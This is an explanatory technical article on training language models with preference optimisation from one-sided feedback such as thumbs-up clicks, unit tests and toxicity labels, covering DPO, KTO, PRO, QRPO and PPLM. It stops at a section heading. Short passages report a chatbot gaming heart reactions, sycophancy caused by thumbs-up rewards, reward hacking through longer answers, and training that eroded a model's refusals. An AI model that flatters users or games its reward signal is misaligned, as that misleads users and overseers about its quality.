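# Preference optimisation when feedback judges single outputs instead of pairs

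## The forms that feedback on a language model can take

Preference optimisation is a stage of training in which developers adjust a language model according to judgements of what it writes, after it has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Usually, someone reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simple way to train on such pairs, known as DPO. The DPO loss requires both a better and a worse answer, so it cannot be computed from a single answer.

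Much real feedback is about a single answer. A user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a program fails its tests, or a moderator deletes a comment, and nobody records what the alternative would have been.

### One prompt, four records

Suppose a shop worker asks a model to write to a customer whose parcel arrived two weeks late. The model drafts reply A, which apologises and offers to refund the postage, and reply B, which tells the customer to be more patient.

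An annotator might read both drafts and prefer A. The trainer then knows which of the two replies to this prompt is better, but not whether either is good. Both drafts could misstate the shop's refund policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same point about preference data in general, noting that the chosen answer is often incorrect and only better than the alternative.

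A worker may instead see only reply A and click thumbs-up. The trainer then knows that A met the worker's own standard, but not how high that standard is or whether the model could easily have produced a much better reply.

A colleague who sees only reply B clicks thumbs-down. The click marks B as something to avoid, but it doesn't show what to write instead or whether the problem was rudeness, length or a wrong fact. The two clicks don't form a comparison, because they come from two people with different standards. If the replies had answered different prompts, there would be nothing to compare at all.

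The last record comes from a toxicity classifier, a program that estimates how offensive a text is. It might give reply B a score of 0.7. Unlike a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the score has degrees, and the same program can score every reply to every prompt for almost no money. But it measures only offensiveness, so a courteous reply that promises a refund the shop does not offer would score as well as reply A.

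The annotator's choice is *paired feedback*, a judgement that one output is better than another for the same prompt. The two clicks and the score are *one-sided feedback*, a judgement of one output on its own.

### What training does with a judgement

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole output is the product of these steps, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

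$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ an output of $T$ tokens. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the whole answer has a probability of 0.01. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens and their probabilities are minute, so trainers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A model seen this way, as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt, is a *policy*, a word from reinforcement learning.

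The simplest way to change a policy is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The trainer collects example outputs and raises the log-probability of each, token by token. Answers with a thumbs-up can be used as examples, but those with a thumbs-down must be left out, because SFT makes an output less likely only as a side effect of making others more likely.

To use comparisons, developers usually train a *reward model*, which predicts which outputs people prefer. They take a language model, replace its last layer with one that returns a single number, and train it on the comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. For the reward model, labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking gave many comparisons.

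The link between rewards and choices is normally the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B equal to the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two outputs have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward output's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts $r$ to make the annotators' choices as likely as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over pairs of a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$.

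This formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding ten to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot fix a zero point, so Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. With one-sided feedback, a model that learns to predict thumbs up or down can estimate the chance of approval as $\sigma(r(x,y))$, so a reward of zero means that approval and disapproval are equally likely. However, each label mixes the quality of the answer with the difficulty of the prompt and the rater's mood.

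Once a reward model exists, the trainer shifts the policy toward outputs with high rewards. Left to itself this goes wrong, because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. Trainers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually the product of SFT, as a *reference model*, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

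The *KL divergence* measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. To compute it here, one samples outputs from the policy, divides each output's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy favours outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the training objective penalises it.

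Such a penalty goes back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Rafailov and colleagues use it because a reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and because without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adds that the penalty helps keep the text grammatical.

A KL penalty does not fully prevent a model from over-optimising for feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot to write replies that users would mark with a heart, among other goals. When they gave hearts too much weight, the chatbot began signing off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", even with the penalty in place.

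### Two kinds of one-sided feedback

One-sided feedback comes in two kinds that call for different methods. *Unpaired labels* include both good and bad marks, on outputs that need not share a prompt, so the trainer can contrast the two groups. *Single-class labels* mark outputs only as good or only as bad, so the trainer has to substitute some assumption for the missing class.

User ratings are one source of unpaired labels. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, observe that users of services such as ChatGPT typically leave only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Unit tests, which are automatic checks on code, are another source, since each generated program passes or fails without anyone reading it. Tests can also yield pairs if the trainer samples several programs for one problem and some pass while others fail, but they yield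 no pairs for problems that the model always or never solves.

A moderation log is usually single-class. It lists the comments that moderators removed, and a comment missing from the list may be harmless or may have escaped notice. Heart reactions to Meta's chatbot are also single-class, but they mark only messages that users liked. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. Han and colleagues created a second class by labelling every message without a heart as 0, then raised the share of messages with hearts in the training data to 10%. This convention is workable, but it gives a good unmarked answer the same label as a bad one.

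Comparisons are scarcer than judgements of single outputs because somebody has to arrange them. Ordinary use of a chatbot produces one answer per question, so a comparison needs a second answer and a person willing to read both. Some members of the public volunteer comparisons on Chatbot Arena, which shows two answers from anonymous models and asks for a ranking. However, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) points out that people go there to evaluate models, and that their conversations are shorter and contain more ill-defined tasks than everyday ones. Otherwise, developers pay for comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* estimates that collecting human preference data well costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Old comparisons also lose value, because the outputs compared should come from the model in training or a closely related one. Ethayarajh and colleagues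 describe good-or-bad labels as "more abundant, cheaper, and faster to collect".

Conversation logs contain less feedback than their size suggests. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a large log of everyday conversations with GPT models, and used another language model to classify what users wrote next. Some 82% of the follow-ups expressed no judgement, 17% were negative and 1% positive, so nearly all the judgements fell into one class. *WildFeedback* (2024) gives a lower figure for the same log, finding feedback in about 12.8% of multi-turn conversations. One would expect the share of conversations to be higher than the share of follow-ups, since a conversation can contain several follow-ups. Perhaps feedback clusters in a few long conversations, but it seems more likely that the two pipelines define feedback differently.

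Feedback on single outputs can train a reward model without any pairs. Peng and colleagues graded user reactions on a four-point scale and trained on the grades. Their larger model scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style and length, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On the older RewardBench, it scored lower than seven of the eight.

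The marks can also be biased, because people mark down a model for refusing a request even when it was right to refuse. Peng and colleagues found and corrected about 572 such wrong labels in a set of some 186,000. Without the corrections, their smaller model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

Approval can also mislead. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. Because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, OpenAI thought this signal had probably made the problem worse, alongside other changes. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports a starker case with simulated customers who could not see whether the assistant had completed their task. A small model trained each night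 on the attempts that customers appeared to approve of, and 80% of those attempts were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant.

### Toxicity as the running case

Toxic text is convenient for comparing methods because every form of feedback is available for it. Comments that moderators have removed provide bad examples, and comments labelled toxic or non-toxic provide both good and bad ones. A classifier can create a preference pair by scoring two continuations of the same prompt.

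The standard test comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt for the model to continue. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic, but the non-toxic ones make the more interesting test.

Gehman and colleagues scored text with Perspective API, a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. Its makers define a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The score runs from 0 to 1 and approximates the probability that a text is toxic. Most published detoxification results depend on this one classifier, which has known biases. It will go out of service after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition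 Period*.

Two measures summarise the scores. For *maximum toxicity*, the tester samples 25 continuations of each prompt, keeps the highest score among them, and averages over prompts:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; \max_{i \le 25} \; t(y_{p,i})$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of prompts, $y_{p,i}$ the $i$-th continuation of prompt $p$, and $t$ the classifier's score. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that most detoxification work starts from, had a maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 on the non-toxic prompts.

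Measured toxicity depends heavily on the number of samples. With no prompt, GPT-2's maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 samples and 0.65 over 100. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual test with the same two measures, takes 10 continuations per prompt, so its figures are not directly comparable with those of Gehman and colleagues.

A model could bring both measures to zero by answering every prompt with the same bland phrase, or with gibberish. Researchers therefore also report *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 20 represents the same uncertainty as choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity roughly means more fluent text.

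Feedback on single outputs lacks the second answer that a pairwise preference loss needs, and researchers have dealt with this in four ways. Some generate the missing answer, for instance with PPLM, which alters a model's internal activations during generation and so can produce a toxic counterpart to a harmless continuation. Others change the loss so that it accepts good and bad labels on unrelated outputs, as KTO does. A third group tries to learn from only good examples or only bad ones. A fourth steers the model without a preference loss, as the detoxification methods DExperts and Quark do.

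## Why direct preference optimisation needs two answers

DPO needs a second answer because its derivation produces a quantity that nobody can compute, and that quantity cancels only when the trainer subtracts one answer's reward from another's. The derivation starts from the KL-penalised objective in the previous section and ends with a loss on the policy itself, so the trainer needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

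### From a reward to a log-ratio

For one prompt $x$, the best policy is the one that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

where the sum runs over every output the model could write. The solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work, multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales:

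$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z(x)$, known as the *partition function*, makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a prompt had only three possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, multiplying each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, gives 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48. Their sum, $Z(x)$, is about 2.79, and dividing each value by it gives optimal probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

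Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the optimal policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

This equation also shows why $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Substituting it into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

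An output's *log-ratio* is the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. A log-ratio of 2 means training has made the output about 7.4 times as likely. The *implicit reward*, $\hat r(x,y)$, is $\beta$ times the log-ratio. For the optimal policy, it equals the true reward minus $\beta \log Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt.

### The term that cancels

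With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ different outputs of exactly 100 tokens, and computing $Z(x)$ exactly requires the reward of every one. Estimating it by sampling is also impractical. $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over outputs drawn from the reference model, and a few very high rewards dominate that average. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate that with $\beta = 0.1$ and rewards that follow a standard normal distribution, a usable estimate takes about $10^{40}$ samples. Most of the average then comes from outputs with rewards about ten standard deviations above the mean, which sampling will almost never produce.

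Now take two answers to the same prompt and subtract their rewards. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both, so it cancels:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on this difference. Rafailov and colleagues therefore take the usual loss for a reward model and put the implicit rewards of the policy in training where the rewards were:

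$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Computing the direct preference optimisation loss takes four log-probabilities per pair, one for each answer under each of the two models. Both answers must have the same prompt $x$ so that the $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms cancel. With a good answer to $x_1$ and a bad answer to $x_2$, the difference $\beta \log Z(x_1) - \beta \log Z(x_2)$ would remain.

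In principle, removing $Z(x)$ loses no useful information. Comparisons don't determine whether a constant has been added to every reward for a prompt, but such a constant doesn't change the optimal policy because it multiplies $Z(x)$ and every term in it by the same factor. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, implicit rewards can represent any preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that the ratios between output probabilities under the target policy identify that policy uniquely, without a reward model or a partition function. Given these ratios, only one set of probabilities adds up to one.

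Direct preference optimisation also worked well in its first tests. Rafailov and colleagues used it to train a model to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time. The figure was 57% for a model trained with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose.

### What one answer leaves unknown

In the three-answer example, the second answer has a reward of 0.1, which is higher than the most common answer's reward. Yet its optimal probability is 0.29, slightly below the 0.30 it started with, because the third answer has an even higher reward. The second answer's reward alone is therefore not enough to determine whether to make it more or less likely.

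A thumbs-up on the shop's apology to its customer leaves the same information missing. It is evidence that the reward $r(x,A)$ is high, but training the policy requires $r(x,A) - \beta \log Z(x)$, which also depends on what else the reference model might have written. If the reference model usually writes something better, the optimal policy gives the approved reply a lower probability than the reference model does.

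The trainer could delete the rejected answer from the loss, leaving $-\log \sigma(\hat r(x,y_w))$. This assumes that the missing answer has an implicit reward of zero. Deleting the preferred answer instead gives NPO, a method for learning from bad examples. KTO compares each answer with an estimated reference point.

A second answer isn't the only exact way to deal with $Z(x)$, however. Matrenok and colleagues fit the implicit reward of each single answer to a numerical target by minimising

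$$\big(r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x) - \hat r(x,y)\big)^2$$

$Z(x)$ becomes computable if the reward is replaced with its quantile, the share of the reference model's own answers to the prompt that score no higher. Quantiles of a continuous reward are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scale, so $Z = \beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$ for every prompt. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\beta \log Z$ is about 0.77, and an answer's target is its quantile minus this value. An answer at the 90th percentile has a target of 0.13 and should become about 3.7 times as likely as under the reference model. A median answer has a target of $-0.27$ and should become about one-fifteenth as likely.

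On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests a program passed, QRPO's programs passed 32.7% of tests on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 20.9% for the starting model. But QRPO requires the trainer to score a sample of the reference model's answers to each prompt, and a log of clicks doesn't contain those scores. With thumbs-up feedback, the trainer would need to know how often the reference model's answers to that prompt get a thumbs-up. Training therefore needs either a second answer to compare or some knowledge of how the reference model's other answers would be rated.

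### How the gradient weights a pair

Training changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the loss. For DPO, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second bracket raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. If the rejected answer's implicit reward is 3 higher than the preferred one's, the weight is about 0.95. Once the preferred answer's implicit reward is 3 higher, the weight falls to about 0.05 and the pair has little further effect.

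Rafailov and colleagues report that without the weighting the model can degenerate, because training keeps pushing on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. The weighting is also a second reason why a single answer is awkward to train on. A thumbs-up gives the direction of the update, but the weight that shrinks the update once a pair is ranked correctly depends on both answers.

### Equal losses, very different policies

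If $\beta = 0.1$ and the log-ratios after training are $+2$ for the preferred answer and $-1$ for the rejected one, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and $-0.1$. The margin between them is 0.3, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.3) \approx 0.554$. The preferred answer has become about seven times as likely, as intended.

If the log-ratios are instead $-3$ and $-6$, the implicit rewards are $-0.3$ and $-0.6$. The margin is again 0.3, so the loss (0.554) and the weight in the gradient (about 0.43) are unchanged. But the preferred answer is now about twenty times *less* likely than before training, and the rejected one about four hundred times less likely. The lost probability has gone to other outputs, which nobody has judged.

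The weakness of pairs is that they fix only the difference between two log-ratios, so both can rise or fall together. The uniqueness result of Kim and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the ratios among all outputs, and a typical dataset has only one pair per prompt.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the same DPO loss also follows from a different objective, in which the penalty for leaving the reference model covers only the answers in the dataset. The KL penalty can't fall below zero when summed over all outputs, but it can when summed over only two, and it is then lowest when each has $1/e$ (about 37%) of its reference probability. The penalty therefore favours moving probability off the labelled answers. If some unseen answer has at least as high a reward as the labelled ones,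 which is very likely, every optimal policy for this objective gives each labelled answer at most $1/e$ of its reference probability. The proof does not establish that ordinary DPO training reaches such a policy.

### Preferred answers that become less likely

In practice the preferred answer often does lose probability, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They tested it with prompts that each contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained three models with DPO on a single random prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts.

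As Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03. Most of this drop was harmless because the probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes". The result was worse for the smaller OLMo-1B, which was trained to prefer "No" to "Never". Its probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most.

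Razin and colleagues trace this to the way a model represents tokens. Each token has a vector, and a DPO update favours tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. When the two tokens are close in meaning, much of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred answer. For longer answers, they measure similarity with a score computed from the model's internal states:

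$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \big\langle H(y_w), H(y_l) \big\rangle - \big\| H(y_w) \big\|^2$$

Here $H(y)$ is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of $y$, and a higher score means a more similar pair.

Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on unsafe test prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop more effectively than the more common remedy of adding an SFT term to the loss.

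There is some disagreement about the cause of displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single DPO step on a single pair worked as intended, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. It also made answers similar in meaning to the preferred one more likely. The paper suggests that this spillover between examples could cause displacement in larger datasets. Spillover may well contribute, but the one-prompt experiments rule it out as the only cause.

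More training makes the problem worse. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs (passes through the data). Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. The trained model's win rate against its starting point fell from 51.8% after one epoch to 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four.

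Their alternative loss, SquaredPO, multiplies $\beta$ by the reference probability divided by the policy's probability, separately for each answer, so the restraint on an answer grows as it becomes less likely. SquaredPO stayed at about 51% throughout, barely better than no training, and only 4.21% of the summaries whose probability fell in the first epoch kept falling. It therefore protected against damage more than it improved the model. DPO was slightly ahead after one epoch, so some displacement is compatible with good results. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still lists displacement as a critical issue for DPO and its relatives.

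### PRO: comparing an answer with everything else

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, attribute the problem to the loss, whereas most earlier work studied how the model changes during training. The DPO loss stays the same when both answers' log-probabilities shift by the same amount, which they call *likelihood underdetermination*. The two kinds of explanation are compatible, because the loss allows the preferred answer's probability to fall and the model's representations affect whether it does.

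Their diagnosis starts from a way of splitting the DPO loss in two. For a single pair with margin $d = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)$, the split is an identity that anyone can check:

$$-\log \sigma(d) = -\frac{d}{2} + \Big[-\tfrac12 \log \sigma(d) - \tfrac12 \log \sigma(-d)\Big]$$

The first part, which Guo and colleagues call the optimiser, rewards a high $\hat r$ for the preferred answer and a low one for the rejected answer, each with weight one half. It sums a separate term for each answer, so it would work equally well with unpaired labels. In the general version, each answer has a score $s(y)$, equal to its chance of beating a random alternative minus one half.

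The bracketed term is the regulariser. It is the same whichever answer won, and it is smallest when $d = 0$, where the policy has changed both answers' probabilities by the same factor. Up to a constant, it is the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability $\sigma(d)$. If applied to all possible pairs of outputs, it would hold the whole policy near the reference model. Ordinary DPO applies it only to the labelled pair, so multiplying both answers' probabilities by the same factor does not change it. Because the regulariser uses no preference labels, it can also be applied to unlabelled answers.

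Guo and colleagues prove that with the full regulariser, an optimal policy, if one exists, multiplies the reference probability of every unlabelled output by the same constant $C$. Answers with positive scores get more than $C$ times their reference probability, and those with negative scores get less. For long answers, $C$ is close to 1 because unlabelled outputs have nearly all the probability, so the probability of a preferred answer can no longer fall along with that of a rejected one.

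The full regulariser again involves a sum over all outputs. PRO, short for Proximalized Preference Optimization, avoids it by lumping all unlabelled outputs into one "hyper response" $\mathcal{H}$. Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled answers, so computing it requires no sampling. For a pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PRO\text{-}P}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l) + \sum_{y \in \{w,l\}} \Big(\tfrac12 \log \sigma(\hat r_y - \hat r_{\mathcal{H}}) + \tfrac12 \log \sigma(\hat r_{\mathcal{H}} - \hat r_y)\Big)\Big]$$

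This loss is DPO plus two invented ties, one between each labelled answer and $\mathcal{H}$, the set of all other answers. The probability of $\mathcal{H}$ is so close to one under both models that Guo and colleagues set $\hat r_{\mathcal{H}}$ to zero. In the worked example, the loss is now 1.947 for the policy with log-ratios of $+2$ and $-1$, and 1.996 for the policy with $-3$ and $-6$. Among all policies with a margin of 0.3, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards are $+0.15$ and $-0.15$, which makes the preferred answer more likely than it was under the reference model.

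The same construction handles a single labelled answer. Up to a constant, the loss for one answer is

$$-s\,\hat r - \alpha\Big[\tfrac12 \log \sigma(\hat r) + \tfrac12 \log \sigma(-\hat r)\Big]$$

with $s = +\tfrac12$ for a good label and $-\tfrac12$ for a bad one, while $\alpha$ sets the strength of the regulariser. With $\alpha = 2.5$, the loss for a good answer is lowest at an implicit reward of about 0.85. With $\alpha = 17.5$, it is lowest at about 0.11. The missing rival is, in effect, the mass of everything else the model might write, with an implicit reward of zero. This resembles deleting the rejected answer from the DPO loss, except that the regulariser now supplies a stopping point. PRO doesn't recover $Z(x)$, however. Every thumbs-up pulls towards the same implicit reward, however easily the reference model could have done better.

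Guo and colleagues first tested for *reward hacking*, where a model exploits flaws in its training signal. They treated growing answer length as a sign of it, and trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 comparisons of helpful and harmless replies. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's answers got much longer and worse as training went on, while PRO's stayed steady in length and quality.

They then trained a version of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts with four scored answers each. The table gives each method's best result over a range of $\beta$ values. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a model wins against a strong baseline, corrected for length. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, ARC consists of science questions, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

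| Method | Feedback | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | ARC | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 8.69 | 2.40 | 51.54 | 42.23 |
| DPO | pairs | 18.36 | 19.22 | 61.77 | 43.45 |
| KTO | good/bad labels | 17.39 | 25.69 | 55.38 | 41.00 |
| PRO | pairs | 20.21 | 29.02 | 61.26 | 43.81 |
| PRO | good/bad labels | 20.46 | 30.13 | 59.81 | 42.72 |

PRO's advantage over DPO is large on IFEval and small or absent elsewhere. Its two versions perform similarly, which suggests that replacing pairs with labels loses little. But Guo and colleagues made the labels by splitting pairs, so every prompt still had one good and one bad answer, a balance that real thumbs-up data rarely has.

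PRO was compared with NCA, a method designed for numerical scores. Given all four scored answers per prompt, PRO scored 49.45% on TruthfulQA and NCA scored 45.78%. On ARC, IFEval and GPQA (a set of difficult science questions), the two were within a percentage point of each other.

In a harsher test, with 99% of the good answers removed from Anthropic's dataset, PRO at its default $\alpha$ of 2.5 won only 5.57% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred answers, and KTO won 22.56%. Both models produced strings of repeated, meaningless tokens. Raising $\beta$ up to a hundredfold fixed neither model, but raising $\alpha$ to 17.5 took PRO to 57.21%, above the 53.37% it had reached with all the data. This doesn't show that discarding good answers helps, because the full-data run used the default $\alpha$ and might also have improved with a higher one. Removing 99% of the bad answers did far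 less harm, with PRO winning 48.87% without retuning and KTO 48.33%.

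## Generating toxic counterparts with PPLM so that DPO can be used

The most direct way to supply a missing answer is to generate it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) did this for toxicity in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They had GPT-2 continue a Wikipedia sentence twice, once normally and once offensively. They then gave DPO the normal continuation as the preferred answer and the offensive one as the rejected answer, without a person comparing the two.

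The offensive continuations came from PPLM, which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019). Anything PPLM does to a text besides making it toxic also ends up in the rejected half of every pair.

### How PPLM steers a frozen model

PPLM is meant to produce text $y$ with some attribute $a$, such as a topic, a sentiment or toxicity. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y \mid a) \propto p(y)\, p(a \mid y)$$

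Here $p(y)$ is an ordinary language model, and $p(a \mid y)$ is an *attribute model*, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to have the attribute. The language model already exists, and the classifier takes little compute to train. They are hard to combine because the language model generates one token at a time, while the classifier scores a whole text. PPLM combines them by changing the language model's internal activations during generation, in a direction that raises the classifier's estimate.

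The classifier can be small because it reuses what the language model has already computed. Dathathri and colleagues ran labelled texts through GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters. They averaged the last layer's output vectors over the tokens of each text and trained a single linear layer on the averages. This layer has about a thousand parameters per attribute, and GPT-2's weights never change.

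The activations that PPLM alters are a kind of running memory. For every token it has read, a model like GPT-2 stores two vectors in each layer, known as a key and a value. Earlier text affects later tokens only through this store, $H_t$. PPLM adds a correction $\Delta H_t$, which starts at zero and grows by gradient ascent:

$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t + \eta\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}, \qquad g = \nabla_{\Delta H_t} \log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t)$$

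The gradient $g$ points in the direction that raises the classifier's log-probability fastest. Dividing it by its length gives every update the same step size, $\eta$. PPLM moves in the opposite direction to steer away from an attribute.

The classifier needs a next token as input, but gradients cannot pass through the choice of a single token. PPLM therefore feeds the model a blend of all possible next tokens, weighted by their current probabilities, and the classifier evaluates the result. After three to ten updates, the model computes a new next-token distribution from the updated store, samples a token and repeats the process for the next one.

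Left unchecked, Dathathri and colleagues warn, this soon yields "adversarial or fooling examples", which satisfy the classifier but don't read like real text. PPLM has two safeguards. The first is a KL term: each update also pulls the steered next-token distribution back towards the original one, usually with a weight of 0.01. The second is fusion, which mixes the steered probability $\tilde p$ of each token with its original probability $p$ before sampling:

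$$p_{\text{final}} \propto \tilde p^{\,\lambda}\, p^{\,1-\lambda}$$

Dathathri and colleagues recommend a $\lambda$ between 0.8 and 0.95. Suppose steering raises the probability of an insult from 0.001 to 0.2. Before rescaling, the fused value is about 0.07 with $\lambda = 0.8$ and about 0.15 with $\lambda = 0.95$, so fusion restrains the steering very little at the top of the range.

Generating text with PPLM is slow. Ordinary generation takes one forward pass per token, whereas ten PPLM updates add roughly ten forward and ten backward passes to each token. Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020), in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, measured 148.5 seconds per token on a single graphics card. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports PPLM results for 10,000 prompts instead of the 100,000 used for its other results, because PPLM requires so much computation.

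When PPLM is used to generate training data, though, its extra computation is needed only once. Madotto and colleagues used PPLM to write chatbot replies in a chosen style or on a chosen topic, then trained small add-on modules, called adapters, on those replies. With an adapter, the chatbot needed 0.123 seconds per token, about 1,200 times less than with PPLM. Lee and colleagues also used PPLM to generate training data, but they trained their model to avoid PPLM's output.

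### Turning labelled comments into pairs

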